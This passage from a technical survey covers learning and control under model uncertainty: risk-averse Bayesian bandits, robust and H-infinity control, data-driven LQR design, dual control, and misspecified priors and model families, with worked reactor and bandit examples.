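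For problems where actions do not affect future states and rewards are linear in $d$ observed features, Wang and Zhou bound the agent's regret relative to the action with the highest CVaR under the current posterior. Over $T$ rounds, the bound grows like $\sqrt T\log T$, so the average regret per round goes to zero, but it also grows like $1/\delta$. With ten actions, five features, a noise level of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 12,300. This exceeds the maximum possible regret of 10,000, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a million rounds, the bound is about 15% of the maximum. Wang and Zhou also prove that regret relative to the truly best policy grows more slowly than $T$, both in this setting and in MDPs.

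In *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) point out that the proof of the result for MDPs relies on an exploration bonus that is largest when data are scarce, which is when caution matters most. They replace CVaR with a quantile of each action's value over the posterior and raise the quantile as learning proceeds, especially for actions with few observations. Raising the quantile shifts the agent from avoiding uncertain actions to favouring them.

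Suppose a familiar action has an estimated value of 10 with a standard error of 0.2, and an unfamiliar one has an estimated value of 9.5 with a standard error of 1. Their 5% quantiles are 9.7 and 7.9, so an agent that maximises the 5% quantile takes the familiar action. It would take the unfamiliar one if it maximised a quantile above 73%.

Song and colleagues prove that total regret, averaged over the prior, grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, whether measured against the best policy for the true model or the best value under their cautious criterion. They report strong results in two test environments, one that requires sustained exploration and one where exploratory mistakes are heavily penalised. Their schedule delays risky trials but does not rule them out, so an action that can cause irreversible harm needs a separate safeguard.

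## Feedback control of linear systems with unknown parameters

When rewards are bounded and discounted, a wrong parameter estimate can reduce an agent's total reward by only a limited amount. In feedback control, a wrong estimate can also make the system unstable, so that losses grow without limit. Control engineers therefore tend to check that a controller keeps the system stable for every plausible parameter value before they compare performance.

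### A reactor with one state

Let $x_t$ be how far the temperature of a chemical reactor is above its target, and let $u_t$ be the heating that a controller applies, with negative values for cooling:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t+w_t.$$

The disturbance $w_t$ is random with variance 1. Extra heat speeds up the reaction, so $a=1.01$ and a deviation grows by 1% per step without control. The controller uses linear feedback, $u_t=-kx_t$, which gives $x_{t+1}=(a-k)x_t+w_t$. The loop is stable if $|a-k|<1$, because the effects of past disturbances then fade instead of accumulating without limit.

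The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimises the long-run average of a quadratic cost, here $x^2+1000u^2$. In a stable loop the variance of $x$ settles at $1/(1-(a-k)^2)$, so the average cost is

$$J(k)=\frac{1+1000k^2}{1-(a-k)^2}.$$

The lowest cost is 43.9, at $k=0.042$. Because the cost function penalizes control heavily, this gain corrects only about 4% of the deviation at each step, and $a-k$ is 0.968, close to the stability limit of 1. If $a$ were 0.033 higher than the engineer believes, the loop would be unstable.

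With several states and inputs, the model becomes $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$, the cost becomes $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$, and the controller becomes $u_t=Kx_t$, where $K$ is a matrix. The loop is stable if every eigenvalue of $A+BK$ has absolute value below 1. For known $A$ and $B$, the Bellman equation reduces to the Riccati equation, a matrix equation that standard software solves quickly.

### H-infinity design

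The H-infinity norm of a stable loop is the largest factor by which it amplifies a steady oscillation of any frequency. If $G(z)$ describes the loop's response at the frequency that the complex number $z$ stands for, the norm is

$$\|G\|_\infty=\sup_{|z|=1}\|G(z)\|_2 .$$

In the reactor, slow disturbances do the most harm. A constant disturbance of 1 eventually raises the temperature by $1/(1-0.9675)$, or 30.8.

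An H-infinity controller is designed to keep this norm low, because a low norm protects against model error. If the true parameter is $a+\Delta$, the reactor receives an extra disturbance of $\Delta x_t$. The loop amplifies this disturbance by a factor of at most 30.8, and the result, multiplied by $\Delta$, returns as a new disturbance. By the small-gain theorem, the loop stays stable when $30.8\,|\Delta|<1$, because the signal then shrinks on every trip around it.

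Tolerating larger errors requires more control effort. With $k=0.11$ the norm falls to 10 and the loop tolerates any error below 0.1, but the average cost rises by 57% to 68.9. With $k=1.01$ the norm is 1, the lowest possible, and the average cost is 1,021, about 23 times the optimum.

Because the small-gain argument uses only the size of the error, it also covers errors that change over time or depend on past states, including some forms of misspecification. This generality makes the design too cautious when the error is just one unknown number.

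### Why real parameters need a finer test

Take a weight on a spring with a little friction,

$$\ddot x+0.1\,\dot x+(1+\delta)\,x=0,$$

where $\delta$ is the error in the spring's stiffness. Friction brings the weight to rest whenever $1+\delta$ is positive, so the spring can be far stiffer than expected or lose almost all its stiffness. Yet the small-gain theorem only guarantees stability for errors below about 0.1, because near its natural frequency the system amplifies a force tenfold.

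The theorem allows $\delta$ to be a complex number, which can shift a force in time as well as change its size. A force a quarter of a cycle out of step with the position is in step with the velocity, and at size 0.1 it can cancel the friction. An error in the stiffness cannot cancel the friction, because the force it produces is always proportional to the position.

The theorem also does not account for which parts of the system an error can connect. If one unit drives another and nothing flows back, errors inside the two units cannot create a feedback loop between them. But an error matrix limited only in size can include a connection from the second unit back to the first.

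The structured singular value, written $\mu$, accounts for both kinds of restriction. The engineer puts the parameter errors $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$ on the diagonal of a matrix $\Delta$, and a matrix $M$ describes how the rest of the loop responds to them at one frequency. The loop reaches the edge of instability when $\det(I-\Delta M)=0$, so

$$\mu(M)=\frac{1}{\min\big\{\max_i|\delta_i| \,:\, \det(I-\Delta M)=0\big\}},$$

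with $\mu=0$ if no allowed error makes the determinant zero. Taking the largest $\mu$ over all frequencies, the loop tolerates every structured error smaller than $1/\mu$. For the spring, $\mu$ is 1 if $\delta$ must be real and about 10 if it can be complex.

Unfortunately, the more precise test is hard to compute. *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1993) proves that finding $\mu$ exactly is NP-hard if some or all of the errors are real. Fu, in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, shows that with real errors it is NP-hard even to decide whether $\mu$ is zero. The proof starts from a standard NP-hard problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions:

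1. Each true-or-false variable becomes an uncertain real parameter.
2. Fu builds a polynomial in these parameters that equals zero only if every parameter is 0 or 1 and all the conditions hold.
3. Fu then writes the polynomial as $\det(I-\Delta M)$, so $\mu$ is above zero exactly when some choice satisfies the whole list.

This also rules out a fast algorithm that always gives an upper bound within some factor of $\mu$, however large the factor. Such a bound would be zero exactly when $\mu$ is zero, so the algorithm would solve the original problem.

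When the errors are complex, $\mu$ is easier to bound. Computing it exactly is still NP-hard, but a fast method gives an upper bound that exceeds $\mu$ by at most a factor proportional to the size of the problem. Engineers can therefore get a computable bound by treating real parameters as complex, but this makes the analysis more cautious. As with linked uncertainty sets in MDPs, the hardness results concern the most difficult cases, and Fu still sees room for methods that work on small problems or do well in practice.

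### Testing a controller on random parameters

An engineer who is willing to put a probability distribution on the parameters can estimate the chance of failure instead. The engineer draws $N$ parameter values, checks whether the loop is stable for each, and counts the failures. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share of failures is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\eta$ if

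$$N\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\eta}.$$

If every sample passes, far fewer are enough to conclude that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$. A controller with a higher failure probability would pass $N$ tests in a row with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so the engineer needs

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

For $\varepsilon=1\%$ and 99.9% confidence, the two formulas give 38,005 and 688 samples. Neither formula depends on the number of parameters, because each test has only two outcomes. Random sampling therefore avoids the exponential growth in the number of points that a grid needs as parameters are added.

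The engineer must fix the controller before drawing these samples, because reusing samples that helped to tune it would give too favourable a result.

Calafiore, Dabbene and Tempo (2000) report in *Randomized Algorithms for Probabilistic Robustness with Real and Complex Structured Uncertainty* that this approach often allows considerably larger errors "at the expense of a small risk", and suggest using it alongside worst-case methods. Drawing the samples can be difficult. The usual method for an irregular set is to sample from a larger, simpler set and discard the draws that fall outside the irregular one, which can waste exponentially many draws. Calafiore and colleagues developed efficient algorithms for sampling from sets that combine uncertain parameters with complex-valued errors.

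Critics object that a small failure probability is not a guarantee. The parameters of a real system are fixed, so if they lie in the failing 1%, the loop is unstable on every run. Random samples also almost never include extreme combinations. With 20 independent, uniformly distributed parameters, the chance that all of them fall in the worst tenth of their ranges is $10^{-20}$. That may justify ignoring the combination, but not if a common cause such as ageing pushes all 20 in the same direction. However, the worst-case guarantee also holds only with some probability when the uncertainty set comes from data.

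### Three ways to design from data

Suppose an engineer has estimated $A$ and $B$ from experiments and must now choose a fixed controller. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, propose a robust design:

1. Fit estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ by least squares.
2. Bound the errors by $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$, either from theory or by bootstrapping, which means repeating the estimation on data simulated from the fitted model.
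3. Choose the controller with the lowest upper bound on the cost of the true system.

Minimising the exact worst-case cost over real matrices is intractable, so the third step uses the small-gain theorem. If the model error times the loop's amplification is at most $\gamma<1$, the controller stabilises the true system and satisfies

$$J(A,B,K)\;\le\;\frac{J(\hat A,\hat B,K)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For each fixed $\gamma$, finding a controller is a convex problem, so a computer can try different values of $\gamma$ and keep the best result. In practice the problem also needs a finite approximation, and Dean and colleagues give two versions.

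The plug-in design solves the Riccati equation for the estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) analyse how much performance this loses relative to the optimal controller in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*.

Umenberger and Schön (2018), in *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis*, minimise the average cost over a posterior. The full posterior average is useless here, because the posterior almost always includes models that no controller can stabilise, which makes the average infinite for every controller. They therefore draw $M$ models from a 95% credible region, discard any that no controller can stabilise, and solve

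$$\min_K\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}J(A_i,B_i,K).$$

This problem is not convex, so the method replaces it with a series of convex ones. Each step minimises an upper bound that equals the true average at the current controller, so the average never rises, though the procedure may end at a local optimum. Leaving out 5% of the posterior matters because the excluded models can be the ones that the controller fails to stabilise.

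The reactor shows how the three designs differ. Suppose its $a$ is 0.97, 1.01 or 1.05 with equal probability, and the plug-in design uses their average, 1.01. The worst-case design in the table is the exact one, without the small-gain bound.

| Design | Gain $k$ | Cost if $a=0.97$ | Cost if $a=1.01$ | Cost if $a=1.05$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.042 | 20.1 | 43.9 | unstable | infinite |
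| Posterior average | 0.085 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 120.0 | 71.5 |
| Worst case | 0.106 | 48.3 | 67.0 | 112.4 | 75.9 |

Averaging leads to a cautious controller here because instability has infinite cost. The average-cost gain is much closer to the worst-case gain than to the plug-in gain, although averaging gives bad models no extra weight.

However, stronger feedback isn't always the best response to parameter uncertainty. In *Robustness of Control Design via Bayesian Learning* (2022), Ashenafi, Sirichotiyakul and Satici studied a one-dimensional system over a finite time, which keeps the average cost finite. The best gain rose with uncertainty about the parameter but fell with measurement noise, because strong feedback amplifies that noise. In one case, the predicted cost from the plug-in calculation was 3.1, while the average cost with parameter uncertainty and measurement noise was 14.9.

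### Linear and quadratic excess cost

Let $K_\star$ be the best controller for the true system, $J_\star$ its cost, and $\Psi$ the H-infinity norm of its loop from disturbance to state. The bound that Dean and colleagues prove for their robust design amounts to

$$\frac{\hat J}{J_\star}\le(1+5\zeta)^2,\qquad \zeta=(\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\|K_\star\|)\,\Psi,$$

provided that $\zeta\le1/5$. For small errors the excess cost is at most about $10\zeta J_\star$, which is linear in the parameter error. The proof explains why. The robust design minimises an upper bound, so its true cost is no higher than the upper bound for $K_\star$. That upper bound includes the safety factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which exceeds one by an amount proportional to the error.

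Mania and colleagues prove a quadratic bound for the plug-in design. They compare the two controllers directly in the true system, using the formula

$$J(K)-J_\star=\operatorname{tr}\!\big[\Sigma(K)\,(K-K_\star)^\top(R+B^\top P_\star B)(K-K_\star)\big],$$

where $P_\star$ solves the Riccati equation and $\Sigma(K)$ is the long-run covariance of the state. The true cost is flat at its minimum, so a small change in the controller has only a second-order effect. Since the error in the controller is roughly proportional to the error in the parameters, the excess cost is proportional to its square. In the reactor, estimating $a$ as 1.00 instead of 1.01 costs 7.3% more than the optimum, and an estimate of 1.005 costs only 1.7% more. Halving the error reduces the excess to about a quarter.

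Estimation errors usually shrink like $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ experiments. The robust bound therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ and the plug-in bound like $1/N$.

But the quadratic formula holds only while the loop is stable, and $\Sigma(K)$ grows without limit as the loop approaches instability. If the engineer estimates $a$ as 0.96, the plug-in gain is 0.0107 and the cost is 18 times the optimum. An estimate of 0.956 gives a gain below 0.01, which leaves the real reactor unstable. Overestimating $a$ by 0.05 leads to more control than necessary but raises the cost by only 73%. The plug-in design is most dangerous when control is heavily penalized and the estimate makes the system look more stable than it is.

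How small the error must be depends on the system. Mania and colleagues stress that their guarantee requires much smaller errors than the robust one. *Linear Quadratic Dual Control* (Rantzer, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for a plug-in controller that keeps re-estimating its model. The condition uses a number $\beta$, which is larger for systems that are harder to control, and allows errors of up to about 0.012 for $\beta=2$ but only 0.000025 for $\beta=10$. No single tolerance works for all systems, because an input with almost no effect is hard to distinguish from one with no effect.

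### Simulations and a real pendulum

Dean and colleagues tested their method on a three-state version of the reactor. Each state grows by 1% per step, neighbouring states influence each other slightly, and the objective again penalises control 1,000 times as heavily as deviation. They repeated the experiment 100 times, collecting data from six-step trials.

After 60 trials, the plug-in controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 runs, though in those runs it often had a lower cost than the robust controllers. The plug-in calculation gives no sign that its controller will not work, but the robust calculation finds no solution if the uncertainty is too large, so the engineer knows to collect more data.

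Dean and colleagues also tried a less cautious version that requires stability for all models in the set but otherwise minimises the estimated cost. Its excess cost was nearly ten times lower than the full robust design's. So in this system, most of the robust design's excess cost came from guarding against a higher cost rather than against instability. They had no theoretical guarantee for the less cautious version's cost.

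In *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design*, Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis (2021) reached a similar result by adding penalties to the design problem. A penalty that promotes robust stability did better with noisy data, while one that reproduces the plug-in design did better with clean data. Combining the two worked very well.

Umenberger and Schön used the same kind of system with up to 12 states. They collected 50 trials, designed each controller, and tested it on 5,000 new models from the 95% credible region. The table shows the median share of these models that each controller left unstable over 50 repetitions:

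| States | Plug-in | Robust | Posterior average | Optimal for the true system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.8% | 0% | 0.10% | 61.6% |
| 6 | 58.4% | 0% | 0.18% | 95.4% |
| 9 | 81.9% | 0% | 0.24% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 94.3% | 0%, but no solution in 46% of runs | 0.27% | 100% |

With 12 states the model has 288 unknown parameters, yet averaging over 100 sampled models was enough to stabilise more than 99% of the new ones. The optimal controller (last column) always stabilises the real system, but it failed on most of the sampled models. A high failure percentage therefore shows that a controller has little margin for error, but does not show that it would fail in use.

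The posterior-average controllers also had clearly lower costs than the robust ones on the true three-state system. With only five trials, the robust methods usually found no stabilising controller, while the averaging method found one in most runs.

Umenberger and Schön then balanced a real pendulum on a motorised arm. Each trial lasted at most five seconds and ended early if the pendulum tilted by 20 degrees. The averaging method worked after very few trials, when the robust methods still had no solution, and it used smaller control signals. Averaging did better in these tests than the robust design of Dean and colleagues, but part of the difference comes from the small-gain bound, which is more conservative than an exact worst case.

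### How the designs compare as data accumulate

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that the excess cost of a robust controller can shrink like $1/N$, as it does for plug-in design. The controller minimises the largest excess cost over a confidence region. For several years, robust design had seemed limited to the slower $1/\sqrt N$ rate.

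They found a smaller difference in the constants. Let $H$ measure how sharply the excess cost rises with errors in each parameter, and let $F$ be the Fisher information, which measures how much one experiment reveals about the parameters. With $d$ unknown parameters, the leading terms are, up to fixed factors,

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N}\ \text{ for plug-in and averaging},\qquad \frac{d\,\|HF^{-1}\|}{N}\ \text{ for robust design}.$$

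The trace term adds up the contributions of errors in different directions, while the robust term multiplies the largest contribution by $d$. In the three-state system with 18 unknown parameters, the robust term can be 18 times as large as the trace term if one direction dominates. No method can improve on the trace term as $N$ grows. Fujinami and colleagues have not proved that robust design must be worse, but their simulations suggest that it is.

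With little data, the order reverses. The robust design's guarantee often takes effect after fewer experiments, because a robust controller can stabilise the system with only a rough estimate of its parameters. In simulations, averaging appeared to fall between the robust and plug-in designs, although its proven guarantee requires at least as much data as the plug-in design's.

Averaging and plug-in design also have a practical advantage, since simple gradient methods can handle both and extend to nonlinear systems. Robust design requires much heavier computation even for linear systems. Robotics engineers already average over simulated models with randomly varied parameters, a practice called domain randomisation. For linear systems, Fujinami and colleagues' result implies that the parameters should vary over a range about as wide as a confidence region, so that the range narrows as data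 arrive.

### Inputs that steer and probe

All three designs treat the data as fixed. When a controller is already running, its inputs both steer the system and produce data about it. This is the dual control problem, which A. A. Feldbaum named in 1960.

Suppose an operator wants an output $y=bu+e$ to be close to 1 and pays $(y-1)^2$ in each round. The noise $e$ has variance 1. The operator's prior for $b$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so even the direction of the effect is unknown. After each round the belief is again normal, with some mean $m$ and variance $P$, and an input $u$ changes the variance to

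$$P'=\frac{P}{1+Pu^2}.$$

An operator who minimises only the expected cost of the current round chooses $u=m/(m^2+P)$, which is zero at the start. A zero input reveals nothing about $b$, so the operator never acts and the expected cost stays at 2 per round. An input of 1 in the first round raises that round's expected cost to 3 but halves the variance of $b$, which lowers the expected cost of each later round to 1.66. Over ten rounds the expected total falls from 20 to 17.9, even if the operator learns nothing more after the first round.

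Planning for such gains makes the belief part of the state, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Here two numbers describe the belief, but for the three-state system with 18 unknown parameters, a normal belief needs 18 means and up to 171 variances and covariances, all of which vary continuously. This is why engineers rarely solve dual control problems exactly.

Probing has no value in some problems. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts a theorem of Bar-Shalom and Tse that, with linear dynamics and quadratic cost, the plug-in design is optimal if and only if the inputs cannot change the covariance of the controller's belief. This condition holds when the engineer knows $A$ and $B$ and measures the state with constant noise, but not for the operator, because a larger input reduces the uncertainty about $b$.

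Two papers from October 2026 return to the exact problem. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* examines when the plug-in design is optimal in a one-parameter model with this two-number belief. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* treats several parameters over unlimited time with discounting. Quadratic costs have no upper limit, so the usual contraction argument for value iteration fails. The paper restores the argument by measuring errors in the value function relative to a weight that the belief update preserves exactly.

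A simpler approach is to add random noise to the plug-in controller's inputs. Mania and colleagues show that if the noise variance shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, the total loss over $T$ steps grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, which is nearly the best possible rate. The earlier guarantee for the robust design with added noise was $T^{2/3}$. These rates describe long runs, but choosing probing inputs carefully matters most in the first few steps.

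Other approximations look ahead with a simplified belief. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) presents a method for planning how a self-driving car should merge into traffic. The method predicts future beliefs from the car's planned actions, averaging over the observations the car has not yet made.

Dual control also has a worst-case version. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives an explicit formula for the optimal cost in a special class of systems where the sign of the input's effect is unknown. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, extends this line of work to a wider set of possible vectors $B$, for systems with one input and a known $A$. An adversary chooses $B$ and the disturbances, and the controller guarantees that

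$$\mathbb E\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Sx_t+Ru_t^2\big)\;\le\;\gamma^2\sum_t|w_t|^2,$$

where $S$ and $R$ are the cost weights and $\gamma$ here is the guaranteed gain.

No fixed linear feedback can stabilise an unstable system if the sign of $B$ is unknown, because feedback that stabilises the system for one sign makes it more unstable for the other. Rantzer's controller randomises its input while the data do not yet determine the sign. A random input with mean zero favours neither sign, whereas a predictable input would help under one and hurt under the other. The system's response to the random input reveals $B$. With enough data, the controller stops randomising and becomes the plug-in controller.

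In a simulation of an unstable two-state system with $\gamma=10$, the controller did nothing for three steps because exploring was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised its input for one step and learned $B$ quickly. Learning improves even the worst case here, unlike with rectangular sets, because the same $B$ applies at every step. Rantzer has yet to extend the method to several inputs or to an unknown $A$.

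## When the prior or the model family is wrong

Most of the tests that favoured Bayesian methods drew the true model from the planner's own prior. In practice, the prior may give too little weight to the true model, or the family of candidate models may not include it.

### A prior that is too pessimistic

In the ten-round example, the try-once rule beats always playing safe only if the weight on $p=0.9$ is above about 19%. The Bayes-optimal policy makes better use of an early success, so it tries the risky action at any weight above about 11%. An agent that starts with a weight of 5% therefore never tries it, and its weight is still 5% after ten rounds. If $p$ is 0.9, this agent earns 5, while one that started with equal weights would earn 8.60.

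More data from the risky action would have corrected the belief quickly. Each success multiplies the odds of $p=0.9$ against $p=0.2$ by $0.9/0.2=4.5$, and each failure divides them by $0.8/0.1=8$. Nine successes and one failure multiply the odds by about 95,000, which turns a prior weight of one in 10,000 into a posterior of 90%. Enough data can correct any prior weight except one of exactly zero.

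An optimistic mistake usually does less harm than a pessimistic one, because it leads the agent to collect the data that correct it. Suppose $p=0.2$ and the agent starts with 80% probability on $p=0.9$. Two failures in a row are enough to make it stop, and each risky round loses 0.3 on average. But this works only if the agent can recover from the failures. An owner who turns down an offer of 17 because of an optimistic prior discovers the mistake only after the machine has broken and can no longer be sold.

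Posterior sampling depends less on the prior than Bayes-optimal planning does, because it keeps trying actions that are probably bad. If the prior puts 5% on $p=0.9$, posterior sampling has a 40% chance of taking the risky action at least once in ten rounds. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) derives the dependence for a special case. If the prior gives probability $w$ to the true model, the worst-case regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T/w}$ for a poor prior and like $\sqrt{(1-w)T}$ for a good one. Cutting $w$ from 50% to 0.5% multiplies the first bound by ten, but the average loss per round still goes to zero as $T$ grows.

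That recovery can take longer than the game lasts. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example in which safe actions succeed half the time and risky ones succeed with probability 3/4 or 1/4. The prior gives each risky action only a $1/T^2$ chance of having the 3/4 success rate. With 1,000 rounds and one risky action, the agent has at most a 0.1% chance of ever trying it. If the action is good, the agent almost always loses 1/4 in every round. This is consistent with Liu and Li's bound, which exceeds the largest possible loss when $w=1/T^2$. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out that the standard guarantees for posterior sampling assume a diffuse prior, which makes the agent explore every action enough.

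Small errors in the prior do limited damage over short horizons. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) compares posterior sampling under the right prior $P$ and a wrong prior $P'$. Over $H$ rounds, the average returns differ by at most

$$2H^2\,B\;\mathrm{TV}(P,P'),$$

where $B$ bounds the difference between the actions' mean rewards and TV is the total variation distance. In the ten-round example $B$ is 0.4, so an error of one percentage point in $w$ costs at most 0.8. For errors above five points the bound exceeds 4, the most that any mistake can cost in this game.

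### When every model in the family is wrong

Suppose $p$ is really 0.55, but the agent still allows only 0.2 and 0.9. The risky action is slightly better than the safe one. With each risky round, the logarithm of the odds for 0.9 against 0.2 changes on average by

$$p\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+(1-p)\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\;\approx\;1.504\,p-2.079\,(1-p).$$

The average change is zero at $p=2.079/3.584\approx0.58$. In the long run, the belief moves towards 0.9 if $p$ is above this value and towards 0.2 if it is below. At $p=0.55$ the average change is −0.11, so an agent that keeps sampling becomes certain that $p=0.2$ and gives up the better action.

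The process is slow and noisy. Starting from equal weights, the posterior puts more weight on 0.2 in about 76% of runs after 100 risky rounds and 97% after 1,000. An agent that acts on its belief usually stops playing risky rounds earlier, and then gets no more data about $p$.

The true value, 0.55, is exactly halfway between the two candidates. The posterior concentrates on 0.2 because a failure is stronger evidence against 0.9 than a success is against 0.2. The relevant distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to each model's, which is 0.30 for $p=0.2$ and 0.41 for $p=0.9$. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general argument that the average log-likelihood ratio of two models converges to the difference between their divergences, so beliefs settle on the closer model. Berk proved a version of this result in 1966.

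The closest model need not be the most useful one for choosing an action. Here the agent settles on the wrong action only if $p$ lies between 0.5 and 0.58. At $p=0.7$ it becomes certain that $p$ is 0.9 and expects 9 successes in ten rounds when the true average is 7, but it still correctly takes the risky action. With candidates 0.4 and 0.9, the upper limit of that range rises to about 0.69, and an agent facing $p=0.65$ would eventually lose 0.15 per round.

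### When actions determine the evidence

When an agent's actions affect the data, they can also affect which model is closest to the truth. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies this case for a Bayesian agent whose model family may not contain the truth. It assumes that every observation is possible under every model. Otherwise, a single observation could give all the models zero probability and leave Bayes' rule undefined.

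Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classified what happens when posterior sampling chooses between two actions using two wrong models. Suppose a firm chooses between prices A and B. Model X predicts an average profit of 2 from A and 1 from B, and model Y predicts the reverse. With normally distributed noise, the data from a price favour the model whose prediction for that price is nearer to the true average.

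| True average profit from A and B | Data from A favour | Data from B favour | Long-run belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.2 | X | X | Settles on X |
| 1.6 and 1.8 | X | Y | Settles on X or Y, depending on chance |
| 1.2 and 1.3 | Y | X | Never settles |

In the second row, a firm that happens to settle on X charges price A and loses 0.2 in every period from then on. In the third row, each price does worse than its own model predicts, so the firm keeps switching between the two. In both cases the total loss can grow in proportion to time, whereas with a correct family the average loss of posterior sampling goes to zero. Dai and colleagues also found that, under mild symmetry conditions, endless switching among all the models becomes harder to sustain as the number of models grows. Beliefs over a large family are therefore more likely to settle on one model or a few.

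### Parameters that drift

A model family that assumes a constant parameter is also wrong if the parameter changes. Suppose the risky action succeeds with probability 0.9 for 100 rounds and then with probability 0.2. The first 100 rounds raise the log-odds of 0.9 against 0.2 by about 115 on average, and each later round lowers them by about 1.36. The agent needs about 84 more rounds to return to even odds and loses about 25 in the meantime.

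Change in the other direction can be worse. If $p$ starts at 0.2 and later rises to 0.9, an agent that has already switched to the safe action never finds out. An agent can prevent both problems by modeling change, for example by allowing $p$ to switch with a small probability each round. It then has a reason to retest the risky action occasionally, though its model of change can also be wrong.

### Worst case over a set of priors

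A planner who does not trust a single prior can choose a set $\Gamma$ of them and solve

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\Gamma}\int R(\pi,P)\,\nu(dP).$$

If $\Gamma$ contains one prior, the problem is the Bayesian one. If it contains every prior on an uncertainty set, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst model, so the problem becomes the robust one.

In the ten-round example, suppose the agent allows any weight on $p=0.9$ from 30% to 70%. A policy can beat the safe total of 5 only by gaining when $p=0.9$, so its worst prior is the one that gives $p=0.9$ the least weight. The agent therefore behaves like a Bayesian with a weight of 30%, and it tries the risky action. If the range starts at 5% instead, the agent always plays safe and again learns nothing. Using a set of priors makes the agent less likely to act on too much weight for $p=0.9$, but more likely to act on too little.

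### Reweighting sampled models

Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, apply this idea to planning that accounts for learning. They take a finite list of models with prior probabilities $b_i$ and let an adversary replace these with $b_i\zeta_i$. The agent solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\zeta\in\mathcal B}\;\sum_i b_i\,\zeta_i\,R(\pi,P_i),$$

where $\pi$ may use the whole history and $\mathcal B$ limits the reweighting. For CVaR at level $\alpha$, each $\zeta_i$ is at most $1/\alpha$ and the new probabilities must sum to one. In the ten-round example with equal prior weights, the agent stops trying the risky action once $\alpha$ is below about 0.56.

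Their algorithm, RAMCP, treats this as a repeated game in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour:

1. Simulate futures in every model, give each model the adversary's current weight, and store the results in one search tree.
2. Update the agent's best actions in the tree and its average return in each model.
3. Use a linear program to find the allowed weights that make the agent's average return lowest.
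4. Repeat, and finally choose actions in proportion to how often they were best.

The averaging is necessary because the adversary's best weights can jump back and forth between rounds. One version recalculates the whole tree each round, and Sharma and colleagues prove that it converges to an optimal policy. A faster version, which updates the tree as it goes, has no such proof but gave similar results in their bandit test. Both versions try every sequence of actions up to the planning depth, so computation grows exponentially with depth.

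One test of the faster version used a simulated patient with 20 levels of health, three treatments and 15 possible patterns of response. The prior gave 25% probability to the first pattern and about 5.4% to each of the others. The ordinary Bayesian plan ($\alpha=1$) had the highest average return when the prior was right, but its return fell quickly as the true distribution shifted towards bad patterns. The plan with $\alpha=0.2$ was much less sensitive to this shift but earned less under the stated prior. Setting $\alpha=0.6$ gained some robustness and gave up only a little return under that prior.

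With $\alpha=0.2$, the adversary can multiply a pattern's probability by up to five, which is enough to put all the weight on the first pattern. But it cannot give weight to a pattern outside the original 15, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. The shifted distributions in the test used the same 15 patterns, so the results apply to a wrong prior but not to a wrong model family.

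### Distributionally robust MDPs

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, do not need a complete prior. The planner states only how likely the parameters are to lie in each of several nested sets, and then maximises expected return under the worst distribution that agrees with those statements. For each state $s$, the allowed distributions are

$$\mathcal C_s=\{\mu_s:\ \mu_s(O_s^i)\ge\alpha_s^i,\ i=1,\dots,n_s\},\qquad O_s^1\subseteq O_s^2\subseteq\dots\subseteq O_s^{n_s}.$$

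If parameters in different states are independent and the process visits each state at most once, a policy's expected return depends only on the mean of the parameters. The planner can therefore solve an ordinary robust MDP over all the means that the statements allow. Under mild conditions this takes polynomial time.

Suppose the machine's owner is certain that $q$ is at least 0.6 and at least 80% sure that it is at least 0.9. The worst allowed distribution puts probability 80% on 0.9 and 20% on 0.6. Its mean is 0.84, so the method values the machine at 5.7. A standard robust planner would use 0.6 and value the machine at 2.4.

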